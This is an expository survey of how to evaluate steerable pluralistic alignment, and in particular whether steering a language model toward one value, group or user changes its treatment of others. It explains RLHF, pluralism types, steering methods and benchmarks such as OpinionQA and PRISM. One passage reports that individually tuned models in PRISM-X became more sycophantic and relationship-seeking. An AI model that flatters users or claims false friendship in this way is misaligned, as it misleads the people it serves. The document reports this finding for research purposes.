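# Evaluating steerable pluralistic alignment: whether steering a model toward one perspective spills into others

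## Pluralistic alignment and the problem of spillover

Pluralistic alignment research tries to build AI systems that serve people with different values, whereas ordinary training aims at one set of answers for everybody. Much of the work concerns steering, or making a model answer from a chosen perspective, such as a value, a community or one user's priorities. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to invest in nuclear energy to fight climate change, and adds, "Please emphasize social equity and fairness in your response." The answer should now include more about who would live near the reactors and the waste. The user did not ask for changes in how it treats construction costs, the scientific evidence, or obligations to people thousands of years from now. If its treatment of these topics also changes by more than the evaluator allowed for in advance, the steering has spilled over.

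*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) sorts climate questions by four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and ethics toward future generations. In one check, Pan and colleagues gave a model a persona for each value in turn, and a second language model scored its answers to 20 climate questions from 0 to 10 on all four values. Compared with a neutral prompt, the social-justice persona raised social justice by 2.80 points and future ethics by 0.90, but lowered accuracy by 0.75 and technology and economics by 0.40. With only 20 questions, the exact sizes of these changes are unreliable, but the pattern shows why spillover is hard to judge. Pan and colleagues attribute the rise in future ethics to real overlap between the two themes, since someone who worries about unfair burdens on poor communities will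 often worry about burdens on future generations too. The drop in accuracy is harder to justify, because a user who asks for fairness hasn't asked for less evidence. It may occur because an answer that says more about fairness has less room for evidence.

### How preference training averages people

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word of a text by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. They then train it further on human judgments, because predicting text well does not make a model helpful or safe (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Annotators choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for how much people would like that answer. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry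 model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of about 1.39 in A's favor gives 80%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal outcome, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. With a reward gap of 1.39, β = 1 multiplies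 the odds of the favoured answer over its rival by 4. At β = 3 the factor is 64, so an answer with a clear lead in the votes can become nearly the only one the model writes.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It takes pairs of preferred and rejected answers and trains the model to make the preferred one more likely, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that methods of this type solve the same problem as RLHF with the same data. Switching to DPO therefore does not avoid whatever pooling does to disagreement.

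Pooling does little harm when annotators mostly agree. As an example of disagreement, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine an assistant that helps high-school students with college admissions. Its makers ask customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so training teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, and the students who needed the grant lose a lot. This happens because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only which answer each customer preferred, not how strongly they preferred it. If 80% of customers vote against mentioning the grant and 20% vote for it, the reward gap is 1.39 whether the grant is a mild convenience for that 20% or determines if they can afford college.

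Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs and a flexible enough reward model, the pooled score ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating another answer. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers on nuclear power in the order "build many reactors", "build a few", "build none". The other 40% put "a few" first, "none" second and "many" last. "Many" beats each rival 60% of the time. "A few" beats "many" only 40% of the time but beats "none" every time, which averages to 70%, so it earns the highest reward even though most annotators preferred "many" to it. Halpern and colleagues describe a general tendency for broad acceptability to beat strong but divided support, and the classic complaint about the rule is that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

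Averaging still has a use. A system that must take a single action needs some way to choose it, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) grant in their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. The objection is to averaging by default, without acknowledging it, over whoever happened to label the data. According to Türkoğlu, the labelers for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, were about 40 mostly English-speaking people. Collecting preferences from a wider group only partly helps. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a dataset from 1,500 participants in 75 countries, as evidence that preferences about AI answers depend on the person and the context. It also warns that a method can gather diverse opinions carefully and still fail to be pluralistic if training then collapses the acceptable answers into one target.

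### Three forms of pluralism

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) is a roadmap that much later work follows. It argued that fitting the "average" preference treats meaningful differences between people as noise, and it added early evidence that alignment training makes models match human populations less closely. Its main contribution was to separate three things that people might mean by a pluralistic model. An invented example from Wu and Bodhwani, about whether a city should expand car-free streets, helps to distinguish them. The example has three positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, and keep current access.

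Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political term for ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. In the car-free streets example, an Overton-pluralistic model presents all three positions in one response. The hard part is deciding which answers to include, because too wide a range creates a false balance between fringe claims and well-supported ones.

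Steerable pluralism means that one model can faithfully reflect whichever permitted perspective the user asks for. If the user tells it to put access for people with limited mobility first, the model answers the street question from that priority. It might support exemptions for disabled drivers and explain why. Sorensen and colleagues call a response faithful if it is consistent with the requested attribute or follows from it. Somebody still has to decide which attributes to permit, and they give hate speech as an example of one to disallow. Steering toward a broadly defined group can also produce stereotypes instead of the views its members hold.

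Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a stated population gives it. If half the residents want to expand broadly, 30% want exemptions and 20% want to keep current access, then a model asked many times should give those answers in the same proportions. This suits simulated surveys but is less suitable for a general assistant, because nobody has settled which population it should copy, and a common opinion may be harmful.

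These goals can conflict. A model that lists all three positions every time satisfies the Overton definition, but the distribution of its answers does not reflect what residents prefer. Researchers also disagree about where personalization belongs. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, classify it as steerable pluralism because the model adopts one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem, because correctly predicting one person's taste does not show that a system represents disagreement among many people. Their stricter reading seems more useful for testing, since it requires the evaluator to name a human reference, the people whose recorded answers define a faithful result. Steerable models also raise a concern that no test of fidelity would settle. Ziems and colleagues warn that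 a model that faithfully adopts each user's outlook could create a personal echo chamber for them.

### Three kinds of benchmark

Sorensen and colleagues describe three forms of pluralism and three kinds of benchmark, but the forms and benchmarks do not correspond one to one. All three kinds of benchmark measure several objectives separately.

A multi-objective benchmark reports a separate score for each objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. One model counts as better than another only if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on one. This usually leaves a group of models at the top of the leaderboard, and anyone who wants to rank them further has to state explicitly how much harmlessness they would give up for a given gain in helpfulness.

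A trade-off steerable benchmark measures how well one model can be steered to different trade-offs between values. The evaluator picks a set of weightings, steers the model to each, scores each steered version by its own weighting and adds up the results. Philosophers who hold that some values cannot be traded against each other will reject the premise, as the paper acknowledges. This kind of benchmark comes closest to testing steering, but it can still miss spillover. If a weighting counts only social justice, a model steered to it loses no points even if its treatment of accuracy becomes much worse.

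A jury-pluralistic benchmark models each person in a chosen group separately and then combines their ratings by an explicit welfare rule. The choice of rule can change which answer ranks higher. If three jurors rate one answer 9, 9 and 1 and another 6, 6 and 6, the polarizing answer has the higher average (6.3 against 6), but the even one ranks higher under a rule that counts only the lowest rating. The paper includes a formula with one adjustable parameter that ranges from the first rule to the second. The main practical difficulty is collecting enough data, because modeling every juror separately requires many ratings from each.

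### Four ways to steer a model

Prompting is the simplest way to steer a model. The user or developer adds an instruction, a persona or some worked examples to the model's input, without changing its weights. One of the prompts that Pan and colleagues tested casts the model as an environmental justice advocate who centers vulnerable communities. Prompts need no training and anyone can write one, but it is hard to set precise proportions with them. A user can ask for more attention to fairness, but "70% fairness and 30% cost" has no obvious meaning as a prose instruction.

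Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes on its way to an answer. The text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every word or word fragment (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta). Unlike the model's weights, activations change with every text. To find a steering direction for social justice, researchers can run the same questions through the model with a social-justice persona and again with a neutral prompt, then average the difference in activations. When the model answers a new question, they add that direction d to the activations h at a chosen layer, so that h becomes h + αd, where α sets the strength. Because strength is a number, researchers can easily specify 0.7 of one value and 0.3 of another, and they can add several directions at once.

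Developers can also steer a model during training by weighting its rewards. In the simplest version, they fit one reward model per value, multiply each score by a weight, and train the language model on the sum. With a weight of 0.7 on social justice and 0.3 on cost, an answer that scores 5 and 2 gets a reward of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1. Some methods instead use a version of DPO that handles several objectives. The weights make the trade-off explicit, which ordinary RLHF does not. But each model is trained for one set of weights, so a user with other priorities needs a new training run or a second stored model.

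Adapters reduce the computing resources such training needs. An adapter is a small trainable addition to a model whose own weights stay frozen. The common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of adjusting all 16.8 million. Türkoğlu describes a variant, QLoRA, that saves further memory by storing the frozen model at lower precision. Adapters are attractive for steering because a developer can keep one base model with a separate adapter for each value, and swap or mix the adapters.

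Merging, the remaining way to steer, combines models after training. Developers train a copy of one starting model for each value, then average each weight across the copies to make a "model soup". Rewarded Soups trains one copy for each reward and lets developers choose the proportions afterward, so a 70/30 blend needs no further training. Averaging adapters applies the same idea to fewer weights. Averaging two models' weights does not necessarily average their behavior, so evaluators have to test the blend itself.

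### What an evaluator has to ask

Whatever the method, the evaluator first checks whether the value that the user requested moved. The size of that change is the target effect. A large target effect is necessary, but it doesn't show that the model represents the requested perspective faithfully. Wu and Bodhwani warn that "movement is not fidelity" because a prompt that names a social group may change the model's answers a lot by pushing it toward a caricature of the group. They want evaluators to compare both the steered and the unsteered answers with independent human evidence, and to include questions on which groups barely differ, where a faithful model's answers should hardly move.

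Evaluations of steering also need to cover the values that nobody asked to change. Pan and colleagues complain that work on steering activations had typically reported only the target effect, and a study that never measures accuracy or cost cannot detect damage to them. The problem extends beyond moral values. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) covers requests to change a text's reading difficulty but not its formality. Such qualities often vary together, which makes it harder to change one without the other, and the paper identifies this kind of entanglement as one source of side effects.

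The final question is whether the steered model can still serve people with other value profiles, the lists of values with the weight each person or group gives to them. After a developer has steered the model toward social justice, an economist may ask it the same nuclear question and want it to weigh construction costs against the speed of decarbonization. If the developer steered the model with a prompt or by adding a direction to its activations, removing the prompt or direction restores the original model. Training, however, changes the weights, and a model that passes every test on social justice may have become worse at following the economist's request. An evaluator can detect this only by steering the trained model toward the other profiles too and comparing its answers with those of the original model under the same steering.

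## Choosing the perspectives, the people and the questions

Before testing a steered model, an evaluator has to choose what to steer it toward and whose recorded answers to compare it with. The target can be a value such as honesty, a demographic group such as liberals, a community such as an online forum, or a single user. The target limits whose answers can be used. The evaluator can use a survey with enough liberal respondents to represent liberals, but needs a single user's own ratings to represent that user. Honesty has no members to survey, so the evaluator needs people to judge what it implies in each case.

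Demographic groups are convenient because pollsters already record them, but members of the same group often disagree. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) inferred the values behind each person's past judgments and clustered people with similar values. The clusters predicted judgments far better than demographic groupings of the same size. Wu and Bodhwani accept demographic labels as a way to define and audit a population, but not as evidence that its members share a standard view. People choose to join communities, so members' answers may reflect self-selection as well as shared norms.

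Splitting people into finer groups helps only if each group still has enough people. If 60% of 1,000 randomly sampled respondents favour a policy, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. With 100 respondents it is nearly 10 points, which may be larger than the difference between groups that the evaluator wants the model to reproduce.

### Steering toward a value

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) provides a large test set for steering toward single values. It starts from 31,000 situations that people had typed into the online demo of Delphi, a model that gives moral judgments. GPT-4 then listed the values, rights and duties that bear on each situation and labeled whether each one supports the action, opposes it, or could go either way. This gave 218,000 pairs of a situation and a perspective, about seven per situation. For "telling a lie to protect a friend's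 feelings", honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it. In a steering test, the model being tested receives a situation and one perspective and picks a label. Its score is the percentage of labels it gets right.

GPT-4 produced the labels, and people only checked them. Three crowdworkers reviewed each item in a tenth of the data, and all three accepted the label for 87% of those items. Sorensen and colleagues also recruited 613 US annotators from varied backgrounds to review the perspectives on 100 situations, and found no significant differences between demographic groups. These checks make gross errors unlikely. But approving a plausible label is easier than explaining what one's own values imply, and the people who approved a label about loyalty may not care much about loyalty.

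Each situation in the dataset has several labels, so the dataset includes information about values other than the one the model is steered toward. A model steered toward honesty should oppose the lie, but if someone asks whether the friend's well-being counts in favour of the lie, it should still answer yes. The usual test doesn't check this, because it steers the model toward one value and scores only one label for each pair. The labels also don't include strengths, so they can't show how much attention an honesty-focused answer should still give to the friend.

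### Steering toward a demographic group

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from 15 US polls by Pew Research. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions and the answers of 60 demographic groups. One question asks whether the government should give more help to people in need, should give less, or already gives about the right amount.

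Their scoring rule compares the model's whole distribution of answers with the group's. They take the probability that the model assigns to each answer option and calculate the Wasserstein distance, W, between the two distributions. Turning one distribution into the other means moving probability along the answer scale, and W is the smallest possible total of the probability moved multiplied by the number of steps it moves. The score for a question with N options is 1 − W/(N − 1). Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67, while a model that always answers "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

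Santurkar and colleagues tested steering on 22 groups and 500 especially contentious questions. They told nine models about the target group in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biography, and as an instruction to pretend to be a member. Most models moved closer to the target group, but only modestly, and they still matched some groups better than others. These results are mainly of historical interest because the models are now several generations old, but the rule for choosing prompts still matters for anyone who reuses the test. For each question, the steered score used whichever of the three prompts came closest to the human answers. This gave the steered model two more attempts than the unsteered model, which had only one, so part of the measured gain could be luck.

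OpinionQA contains all 60 groups' answers to the same questions, but its steering score uses only the requested group's answers. An evaluator who uses the other groups' answers to measure spillover has to account for overlap between groups. A respondent can be liberal, Protestant and over 65, so if steering toward liberals changes how well a model matches people over 65, some of that change may be correct.

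### Training models to reason about a perspective

*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) used both test sets to check whether small models become more steerable if they write out their reasoning before they answer. It simplified OpinionQA by asking only for a group's most common answer, which gave 91,000 question-group pairs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the small open model Llama 3 8B, with OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4.1 for comparison.

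| Model and method | Value Kaleidoscope | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompt to reason, no training | 62.4 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to answer directly | 77.1 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on reasoning from GPT-4.1 Mini | 76.9 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the dataset's own explanations | 78.7 | no explanations available |
| Llama 3 8B, reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 72.3 |
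| GPT-4.1, prompt to reason, no training | 76.5 | 66.3 |

Reinforcement learning worked best. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer, and received a reward of 1 if the answer matched the dataset and 0 otherwise. This method matched the other training methods on Value Kaleidoscope with only 10–20% of the examples. It was also the most accurate method for Qwen2.5 7B, another small open model, with 81.3% and 70.2%. Modular Pluralism, an earlier system that combines a main model with several community models, reached 63.3% on Value Kaleidoscope with Llama 3 8B, though it wasn't trained on labelled examples from the dataset.

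Zhang and colleagues describe the explanations in Value Kaleidoscope as human-written, but according to the dataset's creators, GPT-4 wrote them. The 1.6-point advantage of training on these explanations over training on direct answers is therefore not evidence that training on human reasoning works better.

The reward depended only on the final label, so the model could change how it treated every other value without affecting its reward or accuracy. Zhang and colleagues ran an automatic filter on the Value Kaleidoscope reasoning, which flagged offensive content, almost all of it violent, in 10.05% of the reasoning after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.75% before training. They also gave the reasoning to another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without revealing the requested perspective, and asked it to work out the answer. It recovered the trained model's answer in 77.3% of the Value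 Kaleidoscope cases, compared with 89.6% for the model trained on GPT-4.1 Mini's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues read 20 of the failures and found competing viewpoints in all of them, so the model was discussing values that nobody had requested, but they did not score whether it described those values fairly.

### Steering toward a profile of several attributes

Most people care about more than one thing at a time, so *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reworks two existing datasets so that the target is a value profile, with a number from 0 to 1 for each attribute it includes.

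The Moral Integrity Corpus contains moral questions from Reddit with answers from chatbots. In one item, someone asks whether it is better to end a relationship amicably or burn all bridges. One answer recommends trying to stay friends and the other recommends burning the bridges. Three crowdworkers each wrote a moral rule that applied to the answer, noted whether the answer agreed with it, and linked the rule to one or more of six moral foundations: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, Adams and colleagues counted agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and anything else as 0, then added the three workers' numbers and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1. If two workers think that an answer agrees with a rule about care and the third doesn't mention care, the total is 2 and the label for care is (2 + 3)/6 = 0.83. Their test set has 336 scenarios.

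HelpSteer2, a dataset for training reward models, needed little change. Each prompt has two answers, which people rated on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. One prompt asks for a limerick about trigonometric equations, and only one of the answers is a proper limerick. The test set has 500 such prompts.

On both datasets, the correct choice is the answer whose labels are closest to the target profile in Euclidean distance, and the score is the percentage of correct choices. Adams and colleagues also proposed few-shot comparative regression, in which a model scores all the available answers side by side from 0 to 100, one attribute at a time, and gives a reason before each score. The prompt includes five similar scenarios with known scores as a rough marking guide. A simple formula, rather than the model, then picks the answer whose predicted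 scores are closest to the target.

With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this method chose correctly 68.4% of the time on HelpSteer2, compared with 57.2% for a prompt that described the profile in words. On the Moral Integrity Corpus, the figures were 58.9% and 54.8%, not far above the roughly 50% expected from random choice. Prompted models did particularly badly on profiles that required low scores on everything, because they tended to favour moral and helpful answers whatever the instruction. The new method reduced this problem but was slow. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it took 221 seconds per moral scenario when the model produced several samples, compared with 11 seconds for the prompt.

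These datasets are the most useful of the group for studying spillover because people labelled every answer on every attribute. But the score ignores any attribute that the target leaves out. Suppose the target is only high care. Answer A has 0.83 for care and 0.33 for fairness, while answer B has 0.67 for care and 0.83 for fairness. A is correct, so a model could score 100% on items like this while its choices became much less fair. Some of that loss would be unavoidable, because the model has to choose A to follow the instruction. The evaluator should therefore compare the average fairness of the model's choices with the average for a model that always chooses correctly. Adams and colleagues calculated such averages for unsteered models and reward models. Repeating this for each steering target would make their benchmark a test of spillover.

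### Steering toward one user

Benchmarks for individual users usually measure whether a model pleases the person it was adapted to. Ratings from other users would also be useful. If Ben likes the answers adapted to Ana as much as she does, steering has probably made them better for everyone rather than suiting them to Ana. Ben's ratings of the answers adapted to him would help show whether those answers have become worse, as they may have if training on Ana's preferences changed weights that his version also uses.

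PRISM, the dataset from 75 countries, can't supply this information directly. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, all linked to detailed personal profiles. But participants rated only answers in their own conversations, so no answer has a second rating from somebody with different values. A new model would also produce new answers that the original participants haven't rated.

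In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) tried to solve the problem of new answers with 1,586 artificial personas, which they generated from US census data and gave personalities and quirks. They paired the personas with 3,868 prompts from PRISM. GPT-4 answered each prompt without seeing the persona and then rewrote the answer to suit it. This produced 317,200 pairs in which the rewritten answer counts as the preferred one. When playing the persona, GPT-4 chose the rewritten answer 96% of the time, which is less impressive given that it had also written the answers. As a check, 80 participants imitated 20 of the personas. Their agreement with GPT-4 was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So people and GPT-4 have similar ideas about what a persona would like, but nobody tested whether real people with those profiles would like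 it.

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, object that models playing personas have more uniform preferences than real people, so they simulate users by combining reward models instead. *PAFO* (2026) describes a benchmark of this type, with eight answers to each prompt and ten reward models that score every answer. Each simulated user is a random set of ten weights that add up to 1, so users can be compared with simple arithmetic. Suppose there are only two reward models, and steering toward Ana replaces an answer with scores of 5 and 6 by one with scores of 9 and 3. Ana's total rises from 5.2 to 7.8 if her weights are 0.8 and 0.2, while Ben's falls from 5.8 to 4.2 if his are 0.2 and 0.8.

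Personas can also judge answers written for other personas. Both kinds of simulation could check one user's steering against other users' preferences, although the usual score covers only the preferences of the user being served. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also covers only the served user's preferences. It tests whether reward models can distinguish an answer that follows one user's rubric from one that violates it, and the best model was right 75.94% of the time.

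*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) includes other people only as an average, comparing each user's ranking of models with the ranking from everyone's combined votes. The average correlation was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. A general leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to what one user will prefer. The gap between the two correlations also suggests that rankings for single users depend heavily on the scoring method, perhaps because each user casts few votes.

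The strongest evidence from real users comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which brought back 530 of the PRISM participants after two years. When shown the preferences they had written down in 2023, 92% agreed that these still applied, so recorded preferences can remain a usable human reference for some time. Each participant then talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary version of Llama, and another was a Llama model with a prompt describing the participant. The other two had been trained on PRISM ratings. One learned from everybody's ratings pooled together, and the other also learned a short code for each participant, which it received along with the participant's messages.

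On a 100-point scale, participants rated the individually tuned model 5.78 points above ordinary Llama and the pooled model 4.33 points above it. The model with a personal prompt scored 3.61 points below ordinary Llama, largely because its answers were shorter. Most of the benefit of tuning therefore came from human feedback in general, and tuning to the individual added only about 1.5 points. Nobody rated a model tuned to a different participant, though the researchers could easily add this test by swapping the codes. If participants liked the model just as much with a stranger's code, the small individual gain would have little to do with their own preferences.

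Unlike the other benchmarks for individual users, PRISM-X measured traits that users had not explicitly requested. A judge model scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two tuned models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking, which includes acting like a friend and claiming shared experiences. It is debatable whether these increases count as spillover. Few people would list flattery as a preference, but participants rated more sycophantic answers higher, even after the researchers accounted for length.

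Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real ones, but they picked the same favourite as their human counterparts in only 32.3% of trials, when guessing would give 25%. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. Simulated users may be good enough to show which model is better on average, but they are weak evidence about whether steering a model toward one person harms another. Many studies also don't discuss whom their simulated users represent. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 studies that used synthetic personas and found that 43% aimed to represent an undifferentiated "general population" and only 35% explicitly discussed representativeness.

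### Movement, fidelity and control questions

To tell movement from fidelity, Wu and Bodhwani compare the distance to human answers before and after steering:

Δ = D(P₀, H) − D(Pₛ, H)

H is the target group's distribution of answers, P₀ is the unsteered model's and Pₛ is the steered model's. D is any suitable measure of distance between distributions. Steering moved the model closer to the group if Δ is positive and further away if it is negative.

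In an invented example, liberals answer the question about government help, and two methods steer the same model toward them. The distance here is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions.

| Answer | Liberals | Unsteered model | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More help | 70% | 40% | 65% | 100% |
| About right | 20% | 45% | 25% | 0% |
| Less help | 10% | 15% | 10% | 0% |
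| Distance to liberals | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Method A moves the model by 0.25 from its starting point, and Δ is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, so all of the movement is toward liberals. Method B moves it by 0.60, more than twice as far, but Δ is 0. The original model underestimated liberal support for more help, and Method B makes it predict that every liberal supports more help. The scoring rule that Zhang and colleagues used can't distinguish the two methods, because "more help" is the most common answer under both. Santurkar and colleagues found this failure in practice. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model from 2022, often put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer and reduced liberals to their most common opinion.

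Control questions apply this test to topics where steering should change little. Suppose that 60% of liberals and 58% of the general public worry about companies collecting their data, and that the unsteered model answers "worried" 58% of the time. Steering toward liberals should barely change that figure. If Method B raises it to 90%, the distance to liberals grows from 0.02 to 0.30 and Δ is −0.28. The most common answer is still "worried", so accuracy stays at 100% on this question as well. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would conclude that Method B works perfectly and has no side effects.

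An evaluator can find such questions in OpinionQA by looking for those on which the target group and everyone else gave nearly the same answers. The groups have to be large enough to measure small gaps reliably. With 1,000 people in each, a measured gap of 2 points could reflect a true gap of zero or 6. Wu and Bodhwani also want any improvement to hold when the steering prompt is reworded, because a model may be reacting to one word in it.

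When a model is steered toward a value, a situation where that value is irrelevant can serve as a control question. In an example from Value Kaleidoscope, economic well-being has no bearing on a lie to protect a friend's feelings, so steering toward economic well-being should leave the model's view of the lie almost unchanged. Value Kaleidoscope produced irrelevant pairs automatically by borrowing values from other situations. Some borrowed values will still apply, so people should check the pairs first. For simulated users, the controls can be prompts on which all the reward models prefer the same answer.

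Control questions work because the correct amount of change is close to zero. They can't settle cases where the requested value is related to others, as when a request for social justice in an answer about nuclear power also brings in future generations. In such cases, the evaluator has to decide before running the test how much change to allow.

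## Deciding which changes count as spillover

An evaluator needs to see all the unrequested changes together before setting limits on them. A table can show this, with one row for each requested value and one column for each measured value. Each cell is the steered model's average score minus the unsteered model's average score on the same questions. In this invented example, the scores run from 0 to 10.

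| Requested value | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | +1.2 | −0.4 |
| B | +0.9 | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| C | 0.0 | −0.2 | +1.5 |

The diagonal cells contain the target effects, and every other cell is possible spillover. Steering toward A raised B by 1.2 points and lowered C by 0.4. The average of these off-target changes is 0.4 if signs are kept and 0.8 if they are ignored. The signed average is lower because the loss in C cancels part of the gain in B. If C had fallen by 1.2, the signed average would be zero even though both values had changed by 1.2 points. A net steering effect, which subtracts the average off-target change from the target effect, has the same problem if it uses signed changes.

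Ignoring the signs creates a smaller problem, because random error then always counts as change. If the error in each cell has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average absolute change will be about 0.24 even when steering has no effect. The evaluator can estimate this baseline by running the unsteered model twice and comparing the results.

Opposite changes can also cancel within a single cell, because each cell is an average. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose the same option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets the overall 50% right, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Evaluators should therefore keep the results for each question and group as well as the averages.

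Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, built a table of this kind for 20 values, with 380 off-target cells. Each of these cells records how much steering toward one value changed how often the model chose the answer that fits another value, given two options. They then subtracted the average of each row and column, because some steering directions have strong effects in general and some values are easy to raise. This isolates the relationship between particular pairs of values, but it also removes general damage. If steering toward A lowers every other value by one point, subtracting the row average turns all those losses into zeros. The original table is therefore safer to report when measuring spillover.

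### Values that go together in people

Some off-target changes are a reasonable part of what the user requested. The best-known theory of which values belong together comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged values in a circle so that neighbouring ones have compatible motivations and opposite ones conflict. Self-direction, for example, is next to stimulation, since people who want independence often want novelty too, and both conflict with conformity. The circle has two main axes. One contrasts openness to change with conservation, which covers values such as tradition and security. The other contrasts self-transcendence, or concern for others, with self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power.

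Surveys of people support this broad layout. *The psychology of romantic relationships* reports correlations of −0.67 between openness to change and conservation, and −0.61 between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. The finer details are less dependable. In *Integrating Turkish Work and Achievement Goals With Schwartz's Human Values*, benevolence correlated at only 0.24 with universalism, which is in the same region of the circle, but at 0.52 with a group of intellectual values. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* found the expected opposition between the main groups, but dependability, which the theory counts as a form of benevolence, fell between self-enhancement and conservation. An evaluator should therefore base the expected changes on correlations measured in the target population, and use the circle only as a rough guide when there are no such data.

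### Whether models reproduce these links

In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave six models a 57-item questionnaire that measures 19 of Schwartz's values. They ran it 300 times with each of five types of prompt. In one type, they told the model to answer as a person who holds a particular value, such as someone who cares about obeying all rules and laws. In others, they gave it a name, demographic details or a short invented biography. For each type, they calculated the correlations between values, drew a map that placed strongly correlated values close together, and compared it with a map based on data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

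Prompts that named a value matched the human map best, with distances of 0.10 to 0.23, compared with 0.42 to 0.92 for the plain questionnaire and 0.12 to 0.71 for names. When a prompt named one value, its neighbours on the circle also scored high and its opposites scored low. This is direct evidence about off-target changes, because the runs differed mostly in which value the same model was steered toward. But such a map mainly tests which values are close to each other and tests less well how strongly they are linked, so a model could put every value in the right place and still portray a person who likes novelty as far too hostile to tradition.

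Later work on political opinions suggests that models do exaggerate such links. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three recent models the demographic and political profiles of real respondents to three US surveys. Across unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, the models' answers were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as the respondents' answers. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in the respondents'. Among real people, many liberals hold some conservative views. GPT-6.1 Sol produced the most extreme results, but it answered all the questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) found that simulated respondents also overstated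 the link between believing misinformation and sharing it.

Bang and colleagues also found that unstable answers can make a model look better than it is. Correlations fell when they raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, and when they added invented life stories or instructions to hold mixed views. But with these remedies, one model's answers were much less stable. When asked the same question twice, its simulated people were only 33–59% as consistent as real people questioned ten days apart. Random answers weaken every correlation, including those that should be there, so an evaluator who finds little co-movement should repeat the questions to check that the model's answers are stable.

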